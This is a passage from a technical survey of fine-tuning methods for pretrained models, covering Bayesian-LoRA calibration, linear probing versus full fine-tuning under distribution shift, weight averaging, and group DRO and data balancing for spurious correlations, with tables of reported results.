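Bayesian-LoRA replaces the single best A and B with a probability distribution over them. For each matrix, it learns a distribution over a much smaller matrix U, which is 9 by 9 in the main experiments. A learned invertible transformation, called a normalising flow, allows this distribution to be non-Gaussian. To make a prediction, the method draws a U for each matrix, expands it to the full size of A or B with learned projections, and adds Gaussian noise. It repeats this, usually four times, and averages the predicted probabilities.

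Like the information bottleneck's, the training objective is a prediction loss averaged over random draws, plus KL terms that measure the distance from a prior, but the draws are of the weights rather than the representation of the text. One KL term has the formula given above for a single coordinate, with μ = 0 and σ² = λ², where λ is now the scale of the noise in A and B relative to the prior. Each entry of A and B contributes ½ (λ² − 1 − ln λ²) to this term, which is 0 at λ = 1 and 0.32 nats at λ = 0.5. If the noise and the spread of U both shrink to zero, the weight correction has the same form as in ordinary LoRA.

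The table compares Bayesian-LoRA with plain LoRA and with temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) by one number chosen on held-out data. The rows run from the smallest training set to the largest, BoolQ, which has about 9,400 questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Bayesian | ECE, LoRA | ECE, temperature | ECE, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
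| WinoGrande-S | 68.0 | 70.9 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 64.9 | 68.9 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.2 | 85.9 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande-M | 73.7 | 74.3 | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 77.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 85.8 | 86.1 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Bayesian-LoRA was better calibrated than plain LoRA on every dataset. Temperature scaling achieved much of the same improvement with one extra parameter, and did better than Bayesian-LoRA on both ARC datasets. On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA had a log loss of 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. Temperature scaling reached 0.68, and BLoB, an earlier Bayesian version of LoRA, reached 0.63. Bayesian-LoRA took 1.23 times as long to train as LoRA and, with four draws, 2.8 times as long to answer.

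To test distribution shift, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and tested on other exams. The two ARC datasets, also school science, are a small shift. The questions on computer science, engineering, law and health from MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects, are a large shift. The table averages the results within each group. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around LoRA's weights after training.

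| Method | Accuracy: source | Small shift | Large shift | ECE: source | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 77.7 | 72.8 | 42.2 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.7 | 72.4 | 43.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 78.1 | 73.9 | 42.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Bayesian-LoRA was 3.9 points more accurate than LoRA on the source, 1.4 points under the small shift and 0.9 under the large one. The 0.9-point gain is probably noise, because differences of a few points can arise without any real improvement. For example, temperature scaling cannot change which answer has the highest probability, yet it scored 44.4% on the engineering questions, while LoRA scored 41.2%. Bayesian-LoRA scored 37.5% on those questions.

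The effect on calibration is much larger and holds under both shifts. But under the large shift, confidence and accuracy still differ by a considerable 15 points on average, and the two simpler corrections came within about 3 points of that. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned newer models on mathematics problems. For Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy was 61.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 61.9% with Bayesian-LoRA, while the calibration error fell from 9.0 to 6.3.

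### Label smoothing

Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing of strength 0.1, which may explain part of the difference in calibration if the other methods did not use it. That part is probably small on WinoGrande-S. Each question has two possible answers, so the smoothing sets the targets to 95% and 5%, and a model that fitted these exactly would still be far more confident than an accuracy of 71% justifies.

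Label smoothing is closely related to the bottleneck. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, rewrites its loss for a smoothing strength a as

(1 − a) · (−log p(y | x)) + a · KL[u ‖ p(· | x)] + constant,

where u gives every label the same probability. The bottleneck's KL term measures the divergence in the other direction, from the model's distribution to the reference, and applies it to z, where label smoothing applies it to the predicted probabilities. The direction matters for confident predictions. If a model gives two labels probabilities of 99% and 1%, KL[u ‖ p] is 1.61 nats and KL[p ‖ u] is 0.64. As the prediction approaches certainty, the first grows without limit and the second never exceeds 0.69, so label smoothing punishes near-certainty much more severely.

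Kudo proves that label smoothing can reach the best possible trade-off between compressing the input and predicting the label if the model is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels. When annotators disagree about the same text, the second condition fails and label smoothing may no longer be optimal.

The earlier experiments Kudo reviews had mixed results. Label smoothing improved calibration and reduced the harm from wrong labels, but the features it produced transferred less well to new tasks. It also worsened selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Selective classification requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, and lowering confidence on all answers does not guarantee that.

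## Training the last layer or the whole pretrained network

Low-rank adaptation and Mixout limit how a pretrained network can change. A simpler restriction is to train only some of its weights. In an image classifier built on a pretrained network, the lower layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. Linear probing freezes the lower layers and trains only the last one, which amounts to logistic regression on the features. Full fine-tuning trains every layer. In ViT-B/16, a common image network, full fine-tuning trains about 85 million weights, compared with roughly half a million for linear probing.

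Linear probing is likely to over-fit less than full fine-tuning when there are few examples. Even with many examples, full fine-tuning may hurt performance under distribution shift because it damages features that were already good.

### Feature distortion in a two-layer network

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with two linear layers. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix B to give the features, and the second multiplies the features by weights v, so the prediction is v·Bx.

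A case with two inputs and one feature shows what goes wrong. The true output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained layer computes x₁ + x₂. This feature is ideal because the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. But x₂ is 0 in every training example.

Linear probing finds the multiplier 2, which is also right when x₂ is not 0. Fine-tuning usually starts from a random or zero last layer, so let the multiplier v start at 0 and the feature's two weights, b₁ and b₂, at 1. Each training step changes b₂ in proportion to x₂, so b₂ never moves. The other two weights rise together until v·b₁ = 2. With small steps, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² at its initial value of 1, so training ends at b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. The network now predicts

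2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The resulting model fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0. Kumar and colleagues call the uneven change in the features "feature distortion". Early stopping does not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 during training, so stopping sooner leaves it further from 2.

The same thing happens with more inputs and features. A training example (x, y) changes B by a multiple of

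(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ,

which leaves the features unchanged for any input perpendicular to all the training inputs. The last layer adapts to the new features of the training data and no longer fits the old features that remain elsewhere.

Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, v is already 2 when fine-tuning starts, so the error is zero and the weights don't change.

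Kumar and colleagues make two main assumptions. The pretrained features must be close to an ideal set that works for both source and target, which is plausible if the pretraining data covered both. The shift must also be large, meaning that target inputs vary in directions the training inputs never covered. They then prove that, as the features approach the ideal, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, no matter when fine-tuning stops. Fine-tuning still has the lower in-distribution error if the features are slightly off, because it can adjust them to the training data.

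With bad features, fine-tuning can do better than linear probing out of distribution (OOD). If the pretrained feature were x₁ + 1.6x₂, linear probing would predict 2x₁ + 3.2x₂, while fine-tuning would happen to reach the correct 2x₁ + 2x₂. The proof does not cover label noise or nonlinear layers, and it covers the two-step method only for perfect features, where linear probing alone has no OOD error.

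### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks, mostly ResNet-50, an older image network. For ImageNet they used a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They used only source data to choose learning rates and stopping points. The table shows percentage accuracy for fine-tuning (FT), linear probing (LP) and the two-step method (LP-FT). The last row gives the average accuracy over four altered or re-collected versions of ImageNet.

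| Source and target | FT, ID | LP, ID | LP-FT, ID | FT, OOD | LP, OOD | LP-FT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL (other photographs) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each class) | 93.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
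| DomainNet (sketches to other styles) | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images, new continents) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet to four variants | 81.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

Across the ten shifts, OOD accuracy averaged 59.3% for fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for the two-step method. The training sets ranged from 20,000 to more than a million images, so small samples do not explain the advantage of linear probing over fine-tuning.

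Both assumptions, a large shift and good pretrained features, mattered. Fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two re-collected test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where the shift is small. It also did better on Living-17, with 71% OOD accuracy against 66%, when Kumar and colleagues started from a network with worse features.

Unlike the penalties that Miller and colleagues studied, the two-step method moved networks off the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues compared networks that all had 97.2% ID accuracy on CIFAR-10, OOD accuracy on STL was 90.2% with the two-step method and 81.8% with fine-tuning.

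The evidence that distortion causes the losses is weaker. In Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model features outside the training directions do not move at all. The two-step method moved both by about 0.001. This fits the theory, but the method also tended to work best with a lower learning rate, which alone would reduce movement. Ordinary over-fitting does not explain the losses well, because fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD and linear probing 67.1% even when Kumar and colleagues used target data to choose the learning rate and stopping point.

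### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning can also train every layer with an L2 penalty centred on the pretrained weights, which is the penalty Mixout approximates. In the two-input example, applying this penalty to the feature weights corrects the distortion. The setting b₁ = 1, v = 2 fits the data and makes the penalty zero, so training would eventually reach it for any positive λ, though slowly if λ is small.

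*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) found that penalising distance from the pretrained weights was much more effective than the usual L2 penalty towards zero, even with early stopping. However, *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports the opposite for datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet, the pretraining dataset. As with BERT's top layers, the pretrained weights can be a poor reference point for a very different task.

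Kumar and colleagues found that the penalty raised OOD accuracy on Living-17 from 77.7% to 80.0%. Giving the last layer a ten times higher learning rate instead raised it to 80.4%. The two-step method reached 82.6%, even though they searched only six settings for it and 30 for the penalty.

Part of the difficulty is choosing λ. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, observe that useful values span a wide range, with small ones giving poor OOD accuracy and large ones causing under-fitting. Their method, DiGraP, modifies a layer's update only when the step would move the layer further from its pretrained weights. In that case it removes a fraction of the outward part of the step, and it adjusts that fraction during training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs from DomainNet and tested it on four other styles.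 Average OOD accuracy was 34.5% with plain fine-tuning, 36.2% with the fixed penalty and 38.0% with DiGraP.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune normally and then move the weights part of the way back:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where θ₀ are the pretrained weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones. They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target. It works best with a network that can already classify before fine-tuning. CLIP can do this by comparing an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choosing the closest, which is called zero-shot classification. The table shows their results for a large CLIP model.

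| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer trained | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Whole network trained | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Last layer trained, then averaged | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Whole network trained, then averaged | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging the whole network gave better results on both measures than either of the two networks being averaged. The third row also limits how much feature distortion can explain, because Wortsman and colleagues began fine-tuning with the last layer that CLIP builds from the class names, rather than a random one, and OOD accuracy still fell by 4.8 points.

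When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores "lemon" 4 points above "orange" for a sketch, and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon". The average favours "lemon" by 1.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model usually had larger margins than the fine-tuned model under shift and smaller ones on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever model is better suited to the image.

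This explanation does not apply to a whole network, because its output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a classifier no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, the error seems to stay low along the straight line between the old and new weights, but nobody has a full theory of why.

Averaging also makes tuning less risky. In one comparison, two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, which a developer who looked only at source data could not have seen. None of the distance penalty strengths tested matched the best results from averaging.

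### Whether the ranking holds for newer models

Evaluations from 2025 do not reproduce Kumar and colleagues' ranking. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) used the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Huang and colleagues used PaliGemma-3B, a 2024 Google model that answers questions about images, and replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA. The table shows average OOD scores. The score for iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, is F1, which penalises both missed animals and false identifications.

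| Model and task | Zero-shot | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Two-step | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DomainNet | 70.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 60.0 | – |
| CLIP, iWildCam | 12.7 | 36.4 | 24.7 | 31.8 | – |
| PaliGemma, DomainNet as questions | 33.8 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 52.9 |
| PaliGemma, general image questions | 37.2 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 59.3 | 53.5 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning only in the first row, and by less than a point. The two-step method did worse than plain fine-tuning in three of the four rows.

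The two studies' ImageNet experiments are similar enough to compare directly, since both used CLIP ViT-B/16 and the same four ImageNet variants. Kumar and colleagues found a ten-point OOD advantage for linear probing, while Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found none, with both methods at 56.5%. Most of the difference comes from fine-tuning, which scored over eight points higher in the later study. One likely reason is that the later study gave the last layer a better starting point, which would remove the main cause of distortion in the theory, but the training recipes also differed in other ways.

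The pretrained model's initial performance on the task predicts these results better than the type of method does. On DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, only 4 of the 16 training methods that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues compared beat the starting model. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak, linear probing did far worse than fine-tuning because the frozen features lack what the task requires. The same holds for weight averaging. PaliGemma improved greatly with training, so moving its weights halfway back to their pretrained values lost much of the gain.

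Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, penalise changes in the features instead of changes in the weights. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, a plain squared penalty on these changes gave an average of 64.5% under shift, against 64.4% for weight averaging and 59.1% for fine-tuning. On iWildCam, fine-tuning scored 35.6, the feature penalty 34.7 and averaging with α = 0.5 only 30.8. They then used a second network to split the features into more interpretable parts, and penalised only parts that had been inactive before fine-tuning. This raised the iWildCam score to 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, but added just 0.1 points on the ImageNet shifts. (Wortsman and colleagues had found that averaging helped on iWildCam, but with a larger CLIP model.)

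A developer can measure zero-shot accuracy on the source before training anything, and a hundred labelled images are enough to tell a strong model from a very weak one. Most of these evaluations still use CLIP, released in 2021, so there is little evidence on the newest image models.

### When there are few training images

With very little data, training even just a new last layer can give lower accuracy than using the pretrained model zero-shot. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* trained classifiers on frozen CLIP features with between 1 and about 13 images per ImageNet class. These classifiers averaged 50.8% accuracy ID and 27.5% OOD, while zero-shot CLIP, which used none of the images, scored 67.9% and 57.4%. On tissue slides, where zero-shot CLIP's accuracy is close to chance, training the last layer on 3,000 to 30,000 images raised OOD accuracy from 51.6%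 to 77.3%.

In the same benchmark, the two-step method often failed to improve robustness on small samples of wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Only weight averaging with CLIP helped on every dataset and at every sample size. For the tissue slides, however, the benchmark used α = 1, which in Wortsman and colleagues' formula means keeping the fine-tuned weights without averaging.

Full fine-tuning on a small sample can lower scores even when the last layer has been trained first. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) tests MAE, a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, with 1% of the training data. Linear probing scored 45.5% on the source and 43.8% on the target. When full fine-tuning followed, the scores fell to 23.3% and 24.6%. The source score fell at least as far as the target score, so this looks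 like over-fitting or unstable training rather than a specific weakness under shift.

Model size can matter as much as the method. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of DINOv3, a recent image network, to detect forgeries, using 5,123 images. The small and medium networks trained unstably and reached average F1 scores of 0.22 and 0.11. The large one reached 0.68, above the 0.53 of the best earlier detector, even though it had the most weights to fit. LoRA raised the small network's score to 0.35.

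Aminbeidokhti and colleagues varied the sample from 25 to 200 images per ImageNet class. Their method, GMixout, modifies Mixout by resetting weights to their running average during training instead of their pretrained values, and by keeping the same random selection of weights for many steps. GMixout balanced ID and OOD accuracy well at every sample size, and LoRA also improved steadily as data were added. With all of ImageNet, GMixout averaged 60.7% accuracy under shift, slightly above LoRA's 59.9%, while the original Mixout averaged 54.4%. Even the smallest sample had 25,000 images, far more than many developers have.

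## Spurious cues and minority groups

A cue is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. If most waterbirds in a set of bird photographs have water behind them, a classifier can predict "waterbird" from the background alone, and it will then fail on a duck in a forest. Developers sometimes know in advance which cue is likely to mislead a classifier. In that case, the shift is a change in how often known groups occur, such as waterbirds on land, while the pictures within each group look the same. A developer who can label the groups can build this shift into the training objective.

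### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird have a matching background: water for waterbirds and land for landbirds.

| | Water background | Land background |
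|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly, but it would be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, would be 0%. If the target contains the same groups in different proportions, overall accuracy there is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst one. This is no longer guaranteed if the images within a group change or a new group appears.

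Sagawa and colleagues used two other tasks. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious cue, because only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. In MNLI, the spurious cue is negation, which is correlated with contradiction, as described earlier. The smallest group is the 1,521 training pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" but follows from the first.

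### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Let L_g(w) be the average training loss in group g, which has n_g of the n examples. Plain training and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimise different combinations of these losses:

plain training: Σ_g (n_g/n) · L_g(w)

group DRO: max_g L_g(w)

In plain training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight, so fitting them poorly adds little to the total loss. Under group DRO, they alone determine the objective whenever their average loss is the highest of any group.

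Training directly on the highest group loss would be unstable, because the worst group can change at every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight, multiply it by exp(η · L_g) whenever they draw examples from that group, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 2.0. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.55. The network's update is then proportional to the weight of the group just drawn. Group labels are necessary for training but not for classifying new images.

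This objective has a weakness in large networks. If a network fits every training example perfectly, all the group losses are close to zero, and so are their average and their maximum. A network that memorises the 56 waterbirds on land and uses the background for everything else then minimises both the average and the maximum loss, and no group has a high loss left to reduce.

### Results with weak and strong regularisation

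Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the sentence pairs. The weak L2 penalty for the image networks was the usual λ = 0.0001, and the strong one was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Early stopping cut training from 300 epochs to one for Waterbirds, from 50 to one for CelebA, and from 20 to three for MNLI. The table shows test accuracy, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

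| Task and regularisation | Average, plain | Average, group DRO | Worst group, plain | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weak penalty | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, weak penalty | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
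| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MNLI, default settings | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The table has no strong-penalty row for MNLI. BERT's default settings include dropout but no L2 penalty, and adding penalties from 0.01 to 10 either lowered its worst-group accuracy or left it unchanged.

On CelebA, the strong penalty alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points and group DRO alone left it unchanged, but together they raised it by 45.6 points. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 38.7 points, group DRO alone raised it by 16.9, and the two together raised it by 24.6.

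Training accuracy explains why the same penalty can hurt under one objective and help under the other. With the weak penalty on Waterbirds, both networks classified every training image correctly, so the low test accuracy in the worst group came entirely from over-fitting. The strong penalty reduced the worst group's gap between training and test accuracy from 40 to 14 points for plain training and from 23 to 13 points for group DRO. It also prevented a perfect fit, and the objective determined which groups the training errors fell in. Training accuracy in the worst group was only 35.7% with plain training, compared with 97.5% with group DRO.

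The 16.9-point gain on Waterbirds with the weak penalty shows that the zero-loss argument is incomplete. Two solutions with almost no training loss can still differ on new images, and group DRO may take a different path to a perfect fit. The results on CelebA and MNLI, however, fit the argument well.

### Allowing for small groups

Small groups over-fit more than large ones, even with a strong penalty. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of this gap to each group's loss:

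max_g [L_g(w) + C/√n_g].

With C = 2, the value that worked best on the validation set, the addition to the loss is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore has to reduce the smaller group's loss further before the two groups count equally. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

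Group DRO also tolerates some errors in the choice of groups. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related label, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person was smiling. This produced 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for plain training with the same strong penalty.

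### Why reweighting fails and discarding data works

A simpler remedy gives each example a fixed weight of 1/n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in its group, so all groups contribute equally to the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that larger models benefit less from this weighting. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network they tried and over 60% for networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

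When a linear rule can separate the training examples perfectly, the weights of a logistic regression approach the direction that separates the classes with the largest margin as the L2 penalty shrinks towards zero. This direction depends on where the examples lie, not on how much each one counts in the loss, so reweighting the examples has no effect in the limit.

The maximum-margin rule has the smallest weights of any rule that classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin. With many noisy inputs, a model can memorise an example by putting weight on the noise peculiar to it, but each memorised example makes the weights larger. The maximum-margin rule therefore tends to memorise as few examples as possible.

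Suppose there are 3,000 training images, 300 of them in minority groups. A classifier that relies on the background has to memorise those 300. The bird is harder to recognise, so suppose a classifier that relies on the bird gets 16% of images wrong and has to memorise 480. The background then gives the smaller solution. If the developer discards majority images until only 300 of them remain, the background classifier still has to memorise 300 images, but the bird classifier has to memorise only 96. Increasing the loss weight of the minority images does not change either count.

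Discarding most of the data to balance the groups works surprisingly well. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these remedies in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, after tuning learning rates, penalties, batch sizes and stopping points. They tried 50 settings for each method and dataset, and ran each setting five times. Reweighting drew examples from all groups equally often, and subsampling cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left only 224 images in Waterbirds. They also included CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or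 not, with groups that depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

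Subsampling and reweighting did about as well as group DRO except on MNLI. Negation words appear in about 7% of MNLI's sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this cue helps with so few pairs that removing it matters less than losing the data.

Plain training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues and 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, although both used a pretrained ResNet-50. Idrissi and colleagues searched a broader range of settings, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Their search used group labels, because they chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the mean fell to 57.9% for plain training, 65.6% for group DRO and 68.4% for subsampling. Group labels in the validation set mattered more than the training objective, since even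 plain training with those labels did better than group DRO without them.

They also restricted the choice to networks with a weak penalty and no early stopping. The mean then fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. This agrees with the memorisation argument that only subsampling removes the incentive to use the spurious cue in a network that fits every training example.

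Worst-group accuracy can depend on which images are chosen from each group, as well as on group proportions. In another Waterbirds experiment, *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small training sets with a fixed number of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% when the selection favoured easy images and 52.2% when it favoured difficult ones. Random selection with the same group counts gave 63.7%.

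### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds images with plain grey. A network trained in the standard way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. A network trained without any minority examples reached 38.4% on the original images and 94% on those with grey backgrounds.

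Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, applies linear probing to the trained network, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. They add an L1 penalty because there are few examples relative to the number of features. They tuned the penalty strength on half of the validation data, then refitted the classifier on ten balanced samples from the full validation set and averaged the weights. The table compares worst-group accuracies, with the results for group DRO taken from earlier work.

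| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Retraining the last layer matched group DRO on three of the four datasets and used group labels only for the validation data. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue when the groups appear in their training proportions. Refitting the last layer on the original training examples instead of held-out data worked considerably less well. A likely reason is that the network had already memorised the minority examples in the training set, so their features looked more reliable than those of new images.

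Last-layer retraining needs minority examples, even though the lower layers can learn useful features without them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) therefore omits it from the comparison on a version of Waterbirds where bird and background are perfectly correlated. The paper's own method, which makes the features of a vision-language model insensitive to the background, kept worst-group accuracy above 90% in that case.

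Retraining can also raise accuracy on one group while lowering it on another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested retraining on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches are a spurious sign that a lesion is benign. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

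Benchmark results also depend heavily on how strong the spurious cue is. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) varied the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA over six levels and refitted only the last layer. After excluding 33 of 200 runs for very low accuracy, it found worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for plain training and averages from 63% to 95% for the robust methods.

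### Generative classifiers

All the remedies so far need some group labels, at least for validation. A generative classifier may avoid this need because it learns something different. An ordinary, discriminative classifier models p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier models p(x | y), which describes what inputs look like for each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

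p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y).

On Waterbirds, a discriminative classifier can achieve a low loss using only the background, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the bird.

The simplest example is naive Bayes, which assumes that the inputs are independent given the label. For yes-or-no inputs, it only has to count how often each input is "yes" among the examples of each class. Ng and Jordan (2001) proved in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that, with p inputs, naive Bayes can come close to its final error after a number of examples proportional to log p, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, may need a number proportional to p.

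The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of a class, the chance that one estimated frequency is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most 2·exp(−0.02m). With p inputs there are 2p frequencies to estimate, so the chance that any of them is this far off is at most 4p·exp(−0.02m). To keep that chance below 5%, naive Bayes needs about 450 examples per class for 100 inputs and about 680 for 10,000 inputs.

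Accurate frequency estimates give accurate predictions only if few examples lie close to the decision boundary. Ng and Jordan show that few examples do if, for instance, a fixed share of the features carries information about the label and the features are independent given the label. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the comparison to more than two classes.

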